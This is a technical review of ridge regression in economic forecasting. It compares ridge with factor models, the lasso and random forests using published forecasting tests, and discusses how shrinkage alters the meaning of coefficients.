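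Ridge's accuracy depends less on the penalty λ than component regression's does on the number of components. De Mol and colleagues chose λ so that the equation left a given share of the target's variance unexplained in the 1959–1969 data, and then kept it fixed. Ridge forecast well when that share was between 30% and 70%. They describe the corresponding penalties as between half and ten times the number of predictors, although the largest one for inflation, 1,751, is about 13 times. Across the 30–70% range, ridge's relative error ranged from 0.56 to 0.64 for production and from 0.62 to 0.66 for inflation. With 3 to 25 components, the relative error of component regression ranged from 0.54 to 0.65 for production and from 0.55 to 0.83 for inflation.

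Ridge forecasts were also most similar to those from component regression at penalties where ridge was at or near its most accurate, with correlations of 0.93 for production and 0.94 for inflation. The correlations were 0.62 and 0.68 with the lightest penalties, and 0.48 and 0.33 with the heaviest. This suggests that both methods succeed because they use the few dominant components and largely ignore the rest.

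Ridge forecasts of production were smoother than the ten-component forecasts. The ratio of forecast variance to the variance of production growth was 0.97 for the ten-component forecasts and 0.49 for ridge with a penalty of 141. An efficient forecast that removes 46% of the error variance should have a ratio of about 0.46.

All of the improvement came from the years before 1985. After that, every setting in the table did worse than the benchmark. Penalties much heavier than those in the table still did slightly better, with a relative error of 0.95 for inflation at a penalty of 3,532, but they produce forecasts close to the benchmark. De Mol and colleagues link this change to a sharp fall in the predictability of US output and inflation. The failure is therefore not specific to ridge, but the strong averages for 1971–2002 describe the 1970s and early 1980s far better than the calmer period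 that followed.

### Why the penalty must grow with the number of predictors

Adding series that follow the same factors raises the eigenvalues of the factor components in proportion. If λ stays fixed while $K$ grows, the ratio $\lambda/K$ in the weight formula shrinks and every weight moves towards one. With a penalty of 131, a component with 0.1% of the variation has a weight of 0.10 when there are 131 series and 0.52 when there are 1,310. The larger weight lets much more noise into the forecast.

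The coefficients point in the same direction. Theobald's limit is the penalty below which ridge is certain to beat least squares. In the single-factor example, with an unpredictable error variance of 1, the limit is 13 for ten indicators and 103 for a hundred.

In Bayesian terms, a penalty of λ implies a prior under which the $K$ standardised predictors together are expected to explain a share $K/(K+\lambda)$ of the target's variance. To keep that expected share constant as $K$ grows, λ must grow in proportion. A penalty equal to half the number of predictors implies an expected share of 67%, while a penalty of ten times the number implies 9%.

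De Mol and colleagues prove that ridge forecasts approach the forecast based on the true factors as both $K$ and $T$ grow. Leaving out constants, the gap between the two forecasts is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K}+\frac{\lambda}{KT}+\frac{K\sqrt T}{\lambda}.$$

The first term comes from noise in the predictors, which averages out as the number of predictors rises. The second is the bias from shrinkage, and the third is estimation error. The bias disappears only if λ grows more slowly than $KT$, and the estimation error only if λ grows faster than $K\sqrt T$. A penalty of $cKT^{1/2+\delta}$, with δ between 0 and 1/2, satisfies both conditions. The number of predictors can grow at any rate relative to the number of observations.

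The proof assumes that nearly all the series carry information about the factors and that their noise is only weakly correlated. It does not determine the constant $c$, so a forecaster still has to choose λ from the data. The guaranteed improvement is also slow, because even with the best δ, ten times as many observations reduce the last two terms by only 44%. Earlier proofs for component regression give faster rates under stricter assumptions. De Mol and colleagues consider the range of penalties that worked well for them roughly consistent with the theorem, but they tried only one number of predictors, so their results cannot show that the best penalty grows in proportion to that number.

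### Random predictors as a penalty

Liao and colleagues show that even if a forecaster knows exactly which series are informative, an unpenalised regression on them falls short of the best possible accuracy when the number of series is comparable to the number of observations. They therefore add irrelevant predictors, which act as an implicit penalty.

1. Add columns of random numbers to the real predictors until the columns far outnumber the observations.
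2. Many sets of coefficients now fit the sample perfectly. Choose the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is the limit of ridge as λ approaches zero.
3. Discard the coefficients on the random columns and forecast with the others.
4. Repeat with fresh random numbers, 50 times in their applications, and average the forecasts.

If $X$ contains the real predictors and $Z$ the random ones, the coefficients on the real predictors are

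$$X'(XX'+ZZ')^{-1}y.$$

The ridge solution has the same form, with $\lambda I$ in place of $ZZ'$. With $m$ random columns, $ZZ'$ averages $mI$, so the noise acts like a random penalty centred on $m$.

Liao and colleagues forecast monthly US inflation one month ahead, using 102 predictors and ten-year windows. Their tuning rule selected 424 random columns, about four times the number of real predictors. The mean squared error was 0.98, compared with 1.10 for both ridge and lasso and 1.12 for component regression. In a second application, they predicted growth in 45 countries using 60 characteristics and data on 45 other countries. The unpenalised regression had an error of about 14 (20 in the paper's introduction). Adding 336 random columns reduced it to 0.94, compared with 1.19 for ridge.

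They attribute the advantage over ridge to the randomness of the penalty, which produces less bias than a fixed penalty of $m$ and, in their view, a pattern of shrinkage that no single λ can reproduce. That seems doubtful, because when the dimensions are large, averaging over the random columns gives almost the same forecast as ordinary ridge with a penalty of $m$ minus the number of observations, plus the effective degrees of freedom. The bias is lower because this penalty is smaller than $m$. For the inflation forecasts, it is a little over 300.

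The 11% gain over ridge probably has more to do with tuning than with the random columns. Liao and colleagues chose the number of random columns by testing forward through time, but chose the ridge penalty by five-fold cross-validation. In their simulations, where they tuned both methods by cross-validation, the gain was at most about 3%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for heavy shrinkage than for adding random columns.

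Adding lags does not have the same effect, because each added lag also removes one observation. Liao and colleagues prove that, for a series of length $T$, this minimum-length method gives the same forecast from $p$ lags as from $T-p$ lags.

### Why the lasso forecasts well with changing variables

The lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, whereas ridge penalises the sum of their squares. Slightly increasing a coefficient that is near zero barely changes the ridge penalty, so ridge rarely sets a coefficient exactly to zero. The lasso penalty grows at the same rate whatever the coefficient's size, so the lasso sets a coefficient to zero if its predictor improves the fit too little. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets those smaller in absolute value than that amount to zero.

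A method that selects variables looks unsuited to data in which every series matters a little. Yet in De Mol and colleagues' test it forecast about as well as ridge with only ten variables, and its production forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with those from ten components. (They print an identical row of correlations for inflation, which is probably a mistake.)

The single-factor example shows how this is possible. Using ten indicators instead of a hundred raises the error variance by only about 0.08, because ten noisy readings already provide most of the available information about the factor. But any other ten would forecast equally well, so chance variation in the sample determines which of the roughly 17 trillion possible sets of ten the lasso selects.

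De Mol and colleagues looked at the variables selected at the beginning and end of their evaluation period. Some, such as commodity prices, interest rate spreads, money and share prices, were familiar from smaller forecasting models. Others were indicators for single sectors or regional housing series. The selection changed over time, although the new variables usually came from the same economic categories as the old ones. De Mol and colleagues suspect that collinearity caused the turnover, but they also consider that the economic relationships may have changed.

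Rolling windows cannot separate these explanations, because time passes between windows. Mullainathan and Spiess avoided this problem in *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach* (2017) by using a single survey of American homes. They divided the homes at random into ten groups and fitted a lasso for house values in each. The groups differed only by chance, but the lasso selected different variables in each and used only a few consistently. Prediction accuracy hardly changed across the groups. Selection can therefore be unstable even when the economy is not changing, and good forecasts do not show that the lasso has found the right variables.

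### Sparse or dense?

If the lasso can forecast well on dense data, its success does not reveal whether most predictors matter. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, published in revised form in 2021, tried to estimate this directly. Giannone had also worked on the 2008 test. Their model assumes that each coefficient is

$$\beta_k\sim\begin{cases}N(0,\sigma^2\gamma^2)&\text{with probability } q,\\ 0&\text{with probability } 1-q.\end{cases}$$

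In this formula $\gamma^2$ is a variance parameter, unrelated to the factor coefficients above. A small $q$ means a sparse model and a small $\gamma^2$ means strong shrinkage. Setting $q=1$ gives ridge with a penalty of $1/\gamma^2$. Both $q$ and the share of variance that the predictors explain, $qK\gamma^2/(qK\gamma^2+1)$, have uniform priors between zero and one. A few large coefficients can produce the same share as many small ones, so the choice between them has to be made from the data.

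They applied the model to six well-known datasets.

| Target | Possible predictors | Observations | Estimated share of relevant predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production growth | 130 | 659 months | Most likely about 23% |
| Growth across countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 countries | Most likely 100% |
| US equity premium | 16 | 68 years | Almost any share possible |
| US stock returns | 144 | 1.4 million | Between the extremes |
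| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very low |
| US court rulings on property seizures | 138 | 312 | Most likely 100% |

Only the murder data clearly favour a sparse model. One variable, the square of income, enters 65% of the time and the others rarely do. In the production data, about 30 of the 130 predictors (23%) enter the model, but no particular group of 100 is clearly irrelevant, because many different sets of about 30 explain production similarly well. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Liberty Street Economics, 2018), a summary by the same economists, adds that selection becomes clearer in all six datasets if the analyst forces $q$ to be very small beforehand.

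Averages of models with at most five or ten predictors also generally forecast less accurately outside the estimation sample than an average over models of all sizes, except for the murder rates. Forecasts from a single small model were usually even less accurate. This is evidence against sparse models, but not clear evidence for ridge, because for industrial production, the case closest to the subject here, the model with all 130 predictors had less support than one with about 30.

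Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, argue that the method itself produces dense results. They added two columns of random numbers to five of the datasets. The model included them 12% and 21% of the time for industrial production, but 56% and 55% of the time for growth across countries, and 71% and 48% for the equity premium. They also replaced the normal distribution assumed for the non-zero coefficients with one that makes large values more likely. The model then included only 7 of the 130 predictors of industrial production more than half the time, and for the court rulings the number fell from 106 to 30.

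Fava and Lopes explain that leaving a predictor out and giving it a tiny coefficient have almost the same effect on the fit, so economists cannot tell from the data which is correct. This weakens any claim about the number of relevant predictors, especially in the small datasets. It matters less for forecasts, which are nearly the same either way. Fava and Lopes used only one set of random columns per dataset. They agree with Giannone and colleagues that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence.

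Giannone and colleagues concede that a sparse relationship can look dense when a few relevant predictors are highly correlated with a large group of irrelevant ones, because the irrelevant group can stand in for them. Macroeconomic series that share a business cycle could easily fit this description. Whether a relationship is sparse or dense also depends on how the analyst writes the equation. If a target responds only to the first principal component, the relationship is sparse in terms of components and dense in terms of the original series.

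Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, measure how much such choices matter by re-estimating three published studies of causal effects that use the lasso or similar methods to select control variables. Unlike least-squares estimates, the selection-based estimates change if the researcher chooses a different baseline category or subtracts the mean from a variable before squaring it. In a study of abortion and crime, there are about three trillion ways to remove redundant control variables. Depending on the choice, the estimated effect on violent crime ranges from −0.22 to −0.11, with a standard error of about 0.1. In a study of Black workers' employment after the Second World War, the estimates range from 0.24 to 0.66.

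They also calculate that if an equation with $K$ predictors has a single non-zero coefficient, the probability that it is even approximately sparse after a random rotation of the predictors is roughly $K^{-K/4}$. With 50 predictors, this is less than one in $10^{21}$.

Rotating the predictors does not change ridge forecasts, because rotation leaves the sum of squared coefficients unchanged. Changing the predictors' scale or baseline category can change the forecasts, so a forecaster who uses ridge also has to justify how the predictors enter the equation. Kolesár and colleagues recommend ordinary least squares unless the number of regressors is close to or above the sample size. Forecasters with 131 series and ten years of monthly data (120 observations) fall under that exception, so this advice does not help them.

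Gruber and Kastner (2023), in *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs*, compare sparse and dense priors for systems of equations that predict several quarterly US series from their own past. No prior forecast best for every variable and period. On average, the best forecasts came from priors that shrink most coefficients close to zero but let a few remain large, with separate shrinkage for each series' own lags. Gruber and Kastner also rank the priors from sparse to dense before using any data, and the estimates come out in a similar order, so the prior largely determines how sparse the result looks.

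A forecaster can also combine the two approaches. Hauzenberger, Huber and Onorante (2020), in *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models*, first shrink all the coefficients and then set the smallest ones to exactly zero. They argue that in a system of equations with thousands of coefficients, the uncertainty about the many tiny ones adds up. The second step often improved forecasts of US output, inflation and interest rates. In turbulent periods such as the global financial crisis, it could make the forecast distributions too narrow, though the resulting losses were small.

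## What forecasting tests have found

De Mol and colleagues' ridge forecasts did better than a simple benchmark before 1985 but generally not afterwards. Chi and colleagues tested the same kind of penalty on more recent data, using 130 monthly US predictors from 1960 onwards to forecast the change in the unemployment rate one month ahead. They refitted the model every month from January 1980 on all the data up to that point. They chose the penalty using the forecasts for 1980 to 1999, then kept it fixed and tested it on forecasts from 2000 onwards.

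### Unemployment since 2000

Chi and colleagues forecast percentiles of the change in unemployment instead of its average. The change should exceed the 95th percentile in only one month out of twenty, so this forecast works as a warning of how bad next month could be. Its loss function weights each point by which the change exceeds the forecast 19 times as heavily as each point by which it falls short. For the median, the two weights are equal. The method is quantile regression with a ridge penalty, whereas ordinary ridge uses squared errors.

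They summarise the strength of the shrinkage in a complexity index:

$$r=\frac{\text{variance of the fitted values with the penalty}}{\text{variance of the fitted values without it}}.$$

They calculate it on the data up to January 1980. An index of 0 means that the forecast is a constant, and an index of 1 means no shrinkage. In ordinary ridge, the index is a weighted average of the squared shrinkage factors,

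$$r=\frac{\sum_i d_i a_i^2\left(\frac{d_i}{d_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i d_i a_i^2},$$

where each component counts according to its contribution to the least-squares fit. If every shrinkage factor were 0.45, the index would be 0.2. In the first unlucky survey sample, a penalty of 5 gives an index of 0.69.

The benchmark ignores all the predictors and forecasts the historical percentile. The table shows the benchmark's loss in the test period and how far the linear model's loss is above or below it, with standard errors in brackets.

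| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark loss | 80.65 | 54.04 | 95.59 |
| Complexity 0.1 | −6.04 (4.41) | −2.32 (1.85) | −25.64 (10.36) |
| Complexity 0.2 | −4.44 (6.58) | −3.80 (2.45) | −26.98 (12.20) |
| Complexity 0.3 | −0.14 (8.21) | −3.00 (2.80) | −28.23 (12.29) |
| Complexity 0.5 | +14.22 (9.60) | +1.23 (3.46) | −23.15 (11.38) |
| Complexity 1 (no shrinkage) | +59.13 (16.65) | +7.14 (4.21) | +27.09 (13.55) |

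For the 95th percentile, complexity 0.3 gives the best result, but a forecaster in 1999 would have chosen 0.2 based on the 1980–1999 forecasts. That choice reduced the loss in later forecasts by 28%, or 2.2 standard errors. The best gain for the median is only 7%, or 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. For the 5th percentile, which concerns large falls in unemployment, the predictors add almost nothing.

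The amount of shrinkage needed also differs between percentiles. The 95th-percentile forecast still beats the benchmark at complexity 0.7, while the 5th-percentile forecast is worse than the benchmark at 0.4. Chi and colleagues explain that a wider range of penalties works where the predictors contain more information.

### Least squares is easy to beat

At complexity 0.2, the 95th-percentile loss is 44% lower than without shrinkage. Half of this improvement only reverses the harm from estimating 130 coefficients without a penalty, which a forecaster could also have avoided by ignoring the predictors. That share is 65% for the median and 93% for the 5th percentile. A large gain over unpenalised estimation can therefore mostly reflect how badly unpenalised estimation performed.

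A harder benchmark to beat is an autoregression, which forecasts a series from its own recent values. Chi and colleagues do not include one, but Stock and Watson do in *Generalized Shrinkage Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors* (2012). They forecast each of 143 quarterly US series over 1985–2008, fitting the equations each time to the latest 100 quarters. Their autoregression uses the last four values of the target. The other methods add principal components to those four values, and differ in how many components they use and how much they shrink them.

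Stock and Watson do not include ridge in their comparison. Their shrinkage methods multiply the least-squares coefficient on each component by a fraction that depends on the coefficient's t-statistic, whereas ridge uses a fraction that depends on the component's eigenvalue. A component that varies a lot but seems unrelated to the target therefore keeps most of its coefficient under ridge and loses most of it under their methods. The table includes two of these methods. Bagging averages the results of keeping only the significant components in many resampled datasets, and Bayesian model averaging weights each component by the probability that it belongs in the equation. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to the five-component regression.

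| Method | Median relative error, one quarter ahead | Median relative error, four quarters ahead | Series on which it beats the autoregression, one quarter | Same, four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.007 | 0.980 | – | – |
| Least squares, 5 components | 1.000 | 1.000 | 85 | 53 |
| Least squares, 50 components | 1.110 | 1.066 | 13 | 18 |
| Bagging | 1.022 | 1.016 | 45 | 40 |
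| Bayesian model averaging | 1.014 | 1.014 | 51 | 39 |

Shrinkage clearly improves on least squares with 50 components. But for most series, it forecasts less accurately than the autoregression, which uses only that series' own past values. Even the better of the two shrinkage methods beats the autoregression on only 51 of the 143 series one quarter ahead and 39 four quarters ahead.

Unemployment is an exception. One quarter ahead, the autoregression's median error for unemployment series is 14% higher than the five-component regression's, and Bayesian model averaging does about as well as the five-component regression. Forecasts of inventories and new orders also improve. Shrinkage does no better than the autoregression for prices or the components of GDP. Since unemployment is among the series that gain most from a large dataset, Chi and colleagues' results may not carry over to other targets.

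### Ridge forecasts of US inflation

The best source for a direct comparison between ridge and an autoregression is *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (2021), by Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues. They used 122 series to forecast monthly US consumer price inflation for the 312 months from January 1990 to December 2015, at every horizon from one to twelve months. They also added up the monthly forecasts to predict inflation over the following year.

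The table gives root mean squared errors relative to a random walk. For single months, the figures are averages over the twelve horizons. The trend model separates inflation into a slow-moving trend and temporary noise. A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past months into groups by their predictor values and forecasts the average outcome of the group that the current month belongs to.

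| | Single months, 1990–2000 | Single months, 2001–2015 | Whole year, 1990–2000 | Whole year, 2001–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Trend model | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Factor model | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.51 | 1.10 |
| Lasso | 0.85 | 0.75 | 1.24 | 0.91 |
| Ridge | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

For single months over the whole period, ridge's root mean squared error was about 6% lower than the autoregression's (about 12% lower in mean squared error). The reduction in root mean squared error was around 3–4% in the 1990s and 7% after 2000. In the 1990s, ridge was no better than the autoregression at forecasting six to eight months ahead.

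Ridge's advantage in the study's headline averages is 9% because they include whole-year forecasts as a thirteenth horizon. The autoregression predicts whole-year inflation so badly that even a random walk beats it, so it is a poor benchmark for ridge. Compared with the trend model, ridge reduces the whole-year error by only 1% in the 1990s and 3% after 2000, so most of its apparent gain for yearly inflation comes from the choice of benchmark.

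### Ridge or a few factors?

In theory, ridge and a regression on a few components should give similar forecasts when common factors drive the data. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues find that ridge, the lasso and a mixture of the two do not improve on the standard factor model, and they find the same with Canadian data. Stock and Watson's results also favour the first few components, but those results are stronger evidence against giving weight to minor components than against ridge, which gives them little weight.

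Medeiros and colleagues disagree, since their factor model forecasts inflation less accurately than ridge in both periods. They think the most likely reason is that factors summarise the data too coarsely to forecast inflation well. They consider it less likely that the predictors lack common factors, because a few large eigenvalues dominate the data throughout. They also consider it less likely that inflation depends on minor factors, because choosing factors for their ability to predict inflation hardly helped.

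The largest standardised ridge coefficients fit this explanation. They were on past inflation, other prices and employment, which suggests that the useful information was in particular groups of series more than in the general business cycle. This ranking is only a rough guide, because ridge spreads coefficients across correlated series. Stock and Watson's results by type of series are similar. The five components help forecast unemployment but make no difference for the typical price series. A forecaster might therefore expect ridge and factors to perform about equally for real activity, and ridge to do modestly better for inflation.

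### What nonlinear models add

The random forest has a lower average error than ridge in every column of the inflation table, but only by about 2% for single months. Medeiros and colleagues also ran a procedure that discards forecasting methods until the remaining ones are statistically hard to tell apart, and it kept both ridge and the random forest at all thirteen horizons. The forest's lead is much clearer for whole-year inflation, where its error is 12–14% lower than ridge's.

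Unlike ridge, a forest selects variables and allows nonlinear effects. To separate the contributions of these two features, Medeiros and colleagues ran a least-squares regression on the variables the forest had selected. The regression forecast better than the forest one month ahead but worse at most longer horizons, and on average it was about as accurate as ridge. Most of the forest's advantage over ridge therefore seems to come from nonlinearity.

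Goulet Coulombe and colleagues separate such effects more systematically. For each forecast, they calculate

$$R^2_{t,h,v,m}=1-\frac{e^2_{t,h,v,m}}{\text{variance of target } v \text{ at horizon } h},$$

where $e$ is the error of model $m$ in forecasting target $v$ at horizon $h$ and date $t$. They then take models that are identical except for one feature, such as the type of penalty or the use of nonlinear functions, and regress this measure on an indicator for that feature. The regression includes a separate constant for every combination of date, target and horizon, so a model gets no credit for an easy month. The coefficient on the indicator is the average accuracy gained from the feature.

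One of their nonlinear methods, kernel ridge regression, extends ridge. The ridge forecast can be written as a weighted sum with one term, $x_i'x_t$, for each past observation, which measures how similar the predictors in period $i$ were to their values today. Kernel ridge regression replaces these terms with a nonlinear measure of similarity and keeps the penalty. The forecaster can then allow for curves and interactions without listing them as extra predictors.

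They find that nonlinearity improves forecasts substantially for all five targets, especially at long horizons, whereas changing the penalty does not. Nonlinearity helps most when uncertainty is high, when credit is tight and when housing bubbles burst.

Chi and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion. They compared the linear model with small neural networks under the same quadratic penalty. At complexity 0.2, the networks reduced the 95th-percentile loss by 27.46, against 26.98 for the linear model. For the median, the linear model's gain was slightly larger, at 3.80 against 3.16. In 1980–1999, the networks did best for the 95th percentile at complexity 0.1, but their gain at that setting was only 16.59 in the test period. The two kinds of model also gave nearly identical forecasts for unemployment a year ahead and for industrial production.

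The disagreement may partly reflect the models tested. Chi and colleagues use neural networks with at most two hidden layers of eight units each, while Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use random forests and kernel ridge. The forecast horizon does not explain the disagreement, because Chi and colleagues also see little benefit from nonlinearity a year ahead. They cite a 2024 study by Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar in which language models adapted to time series did no better than linear factor models or large Bayesian vector autoregressions, but these language models have changed a great deal since then. For now, a forecaster who uses ridge has good reason to try a random forest as well, particularly at long horizons, though the gain may be small.

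### Calm periods and crises

Large datasets tend to help more when the economy is turbulent. Stock and Watson found by cross-validation that, over their whole sample from 1960, the five-component regression beat the autoregression one quarter ahead on more than 75% of series. In the calmer years of 1985–2008, the share was only slightly more than half. The accuracy of the shrinkage methods relative to the five-component regression hardly changed in those years, so predictors in general had become less useful, not shrinkage in particular.

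Inflation fits the same pattern. Monthly inflation was almost twice as variable after 2000 as in the 1990s, and ridge's advantage over the autoregression roughly doubled. However, only 34 of the 312 months were in recessions, too few to establish which method forecasts best in a recession. The random forest and ridge did not differ significantly one and three months ahead, in either recessions or expansions.

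The unemployment result depends on bad months almost by design, since the 95th-percentile loss puts so much weight on sharp rises. The wide standard errors suggest that a limited number of months account for much of the gain. It does not depend on the pandemic alone, because the reduction in 1980–1999 was similar, at 23% of the benchmark loss. (That figure is slightly flattering, since Chi and colleagues chose the penalty on those same forecasts.)

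The pandemic also showed that ridge, like least squares, is sensitive to extreme observations. Chi and colleagues report that after the outbreak, models fitted to squared errors gave erratic forecasts, while those fitted to the median remained plausible. Squaring the errors gives a few extreme months a large influence over the coefficients, and a penalty tuned in normal times may be too weak to limit it. A forecaster who uses ordinary ridge on data that include 2020 must therefore decide how to treat those months, whereas the quantile version limits their influence automatically.

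### Forecasting with the data available at the time

Most of these tests give the forecaster better data than anyone had at the time. Medeiros and colleagues used the January 2016 version of their dataset, so their forecasts for the 1990s use data that include later revisions by statistical agencies. Chi and colleagues also ignore revisions and differences in publication dates between series. This may favor methods that use many predictors, because an autoregression needs only one up-to-date series, while ridge may need over a hundred.

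In *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, Ferrara and Simoni (2020) estimate euro-area GDP growth for the current quarter. They update the estimate in each of the quarter's thirteen weeks, accounting for when data are published. Google search volumes are available from the first week, the first business and consumer survey arrives in week 5, and the first industrial production figure arrives in week 11.

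They have 1,776 search series and far fewer quarters of GDP, so they first keep only the series whose correlation with GDP growth is strongest. They then apply ridge to these series and the official data. For 2014 to early 2016, the root mean squared errors in percentage points of quarterly growth were:

| Week and data | Error |
|---|---|
| Week 4, searches only | 0.289 |
| Week 5, searches and first survey | 0.236 |
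| Week 5, first survey only | 0.181 |

Once the survey was available, adding the search data increased the error by 31%. Ridge did not stop weak predictors from worsening the forecast, probably in part because it applied the same penalty to every variable. A penalty strong enough to limit the influence of the search series also shrinks the coefficient on the survey, which is more reliable. A separate, lighter penalty for official data might avoid this, but Ferrara and Simoni did not use one here.

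Selecting series before applying ridge gave a lower error in every week than applying ridge to all of them. Ridge can handle more predictors than observations, but that does not justify including every available series. The factor-model results are consistent with this because they concern series that mostly reflect the same few forces, whereas most search series were only weakly correlated with GDP.

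Ferrara and Simoni repeated the exercise with the GDP and production figures available at each date. The errors were slightly larger, but the pattern was the same. This is reassuring, although the test covers only nine quarters, none of them in a recession. They also had no simple forecast, such as average growth, to compare with the estimates from the first four weeks, so the results show that search data gave usable estimates but not that these were more accurate than a simple guess. In a separate test on the 2008–2009 recession, estimates using search data were more accurate than those using official data alone.

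### How much accuracy to expect

Forecasters can expect ridge to improve greatly on least squares when a regression has more than a hundred coefficients, but few of them would use least squares in that case. The likely gain over a good autoregression is much smaller. For monthly inflation, ridge is likely to lower the root mean squared error by roughly 3–7%, and by less at some horizons in calm periods. The gain may be larger for unemployment, mainly in warnings of sharp rises, but the clearest evidence for this comes from a quantile version of ridge that was not compared with an autoregression. For GDP and its components, these tests give no good reason to expect ridge to beat an autoregression, except perhaps early in the quarter.

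Ridge's main strength in these tests is that it rarely does much worse than the best method. In the inflation study, its average error over all horizons was 0.762 relative to the random walk, slightly lower than the 0.769 for a forecast averaging all the competing models. A forecaster who does not know in advance whether factors, the lasso or an autoregression will do best can therefore use ridge with little risk, if the predictors are reasonably relevant and the penalty is strong enough.

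## What a shrunken coefficient does and does not say

A penalty strong enough to make ridge a safe forecasting method also changes what each coefficient measures. Averaged over repeated samples, the ridge estimate is

$$E[b_\lambda]=Z\beta,\qquad Z=(X'X+\lambda I)^{-1}X'X.$$

Hoerl and Kennard write the ridge estimates as a matrix $Z$ times the least-squares estimates. Without a penalty, $Z$ is the identity matrix, so each coefficient is on average the effect of its own predictor with the others held fixed. With a penalty and correlated predictors, $Z$ has non-zero entries off the diagonal, so each coefficient mixes the effects of several predictors.

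### How effects mix

In the two-survey regression, with 50 quarters, a correlation of 0.95 and a penalty of 5, the average ridge coefficient on the first survey is

$$E[b_1]=0.64\,\beta_1+0.31\,\beta_2,$$

and the weights swap places for the second survey. The table applies them to three sets of true effects that add up to the same total.

| True effects | Average ridge coefficients | Sum of ridge coefficients |
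|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) | (0.24, 0.24) | 0.48 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.32, 0.15) | 0.48 |
| (0.8, −0.3) | (0.42, 0.05) | 0.48 |

Ridge nearly preserves the sum of 0.5 in every row but divides it too evenly. In the second row, a survey with no effect gets a positive coefficient. In the third, a survey with a negative effect gets a slightly positive coefficient, as it would at any penalty above about 3.2.

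In the third row, ridge is still more accurate than least squares by the usual measures. Its total squared coefficient error is 0.32, against 0.41 for least squares, and its forecasts have an estimation error of 0.034, against 0.040, as long as the surveys keep moving together. Yet the second ridge coefficient has the wrong sign in 63% of samples, compared with 25% under least squares. Mean squared error depends only on how far estimates are from the true values, so a wrong sign adds no extra penalty.

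### Adding and duplicating predictors

Adding an irrelevant predictor to a least squares regression makes the other coefficients noisier but leaves their averages unchanged, while under ridge it also changes the averages. In the next table, only the first survey affects growth, with a true effect of 0.5, and every pair of surveys has a correlation of 0.95.

| Surveys in the regression | Penalty | Relevant survey | Each irrelevant survey |
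|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.45 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.037 | 0.022 |

With twenty surveys, a penalty of 80 gives the best forecasts, so a forecaster who tuned ridge perfectly would get the results in the last row. The only relevant survey has an average coefficient of 0.037, hardly more than the 0.022 on each of the nineteen irrelevant ones. A given irrelevant survey has a larger coefficient than the relevant one in 29% of samples. The forecasts are good because the surveys move together and their coefficients add up to 0.46.

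Exact duplicates show the same thing in its simplest form. A single predictor with a penalty of 5 keeps 0.91 of its effect. If the forecaster enters it twice by mistake, each copy gets 0.48 of the effect, and with ten copies each gets 0.10. In general, each of $m$ copies gets a share

$$\frac{T}{mT+\lambda}.$$

Together, the copies keep 0.95 of the effect when there are two and 0.99 when there are ten, because spreading an effect over $m$ coefficients divides the penalty on it by $m$. Entering many versions of a series therefore shrinks its total effect less, whether or not the forecaster intends that.

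Statisticians who select variables regard this equal treatment as an advantage. *Scalable Sparse Cox's Regression for Large-Scale Survival Data via Broken Adaptive Ridge* (2017) calls it a grouping property, since a good selection method should keep or drop a cluster of related variables as a whole. But it also means the coefficients don't show which variable in the cluster matters.

### Why the largest coefficient may not belong to the most important series

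Suppose growth depends equally on credit conditions and business confidence, which are uncorrelated, and the dataset has one credit series and ten nearly identical confidence surveys. With true effects of 0.5 each, 50 quarters of data and a penalty of 5, the ridge coefficient is about 0.45 on the credit series and about 0.05 on each confidence survey. Ranking the series by coefficient size would put credit far ahead, although the only difference is that the dataset has more measures of confidence. In a panel of 130 series, a series with a coefficient close to zero can therefore still reflect an important economic force, because many other series may reflect it too.

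The ranking also depends on how much each predictor varied in the sample. If a one-point rise in an interest rate lowers growth by 0.2 points, its standardised coefficient is −0.4 in a sample where the rate has a standard deviation of 2 points, and −0.04 in a decade when the standard deviation was 0.2. The second coefficient is smaller only because the rate varied less, but a reader could easily mistake it for a weak effect.

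Sardy, in *On the practice of rescaling covariates*, also objects that even in least squares, the sizes of standardised coefficients do not show their relative significance, because the coefficients have the same units but not the same precision. (In the Longley employment regression, the least-squares coefficient on GNP is five times as large as the one on the armed forces but much less certain.) Sardy proposes scaling each predictor in proportion to the standard error of its least-squares coefficient, which lightens the penalty on predictors that overlap with others.

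This can change the order of the coefficients, for example when a third series with an effect of 0.4, uncorrelated with both surveys, is added to the two surveys with true effects of 0.5 and 0.

| | First survey | Second survey | Third series |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Ridge, usual standardisation | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Ridge, Sardy's scaling | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

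With the usual standardisation and a penalty of 5, the third series ranks first because no closely correlated series shares its effect. Sardy's scaling, set to give the third series the same penalty as before, restores the true order. But it removes most of the shrinkage in the weak direction, where the variance rises from 0.044 to 0.28, compared with 0.40 for least squares.

### Prediction, effects with others held fixed, and causes

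Readers may want a regression coefficient to answer at least three questions: what they can infer about the target from that predictor alone, how the forecast should differ between two cases that differ only in that predictor, and what would happen if someone changed the predictor. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* separates the first two and notes that multiple regression coefficients answer the second.

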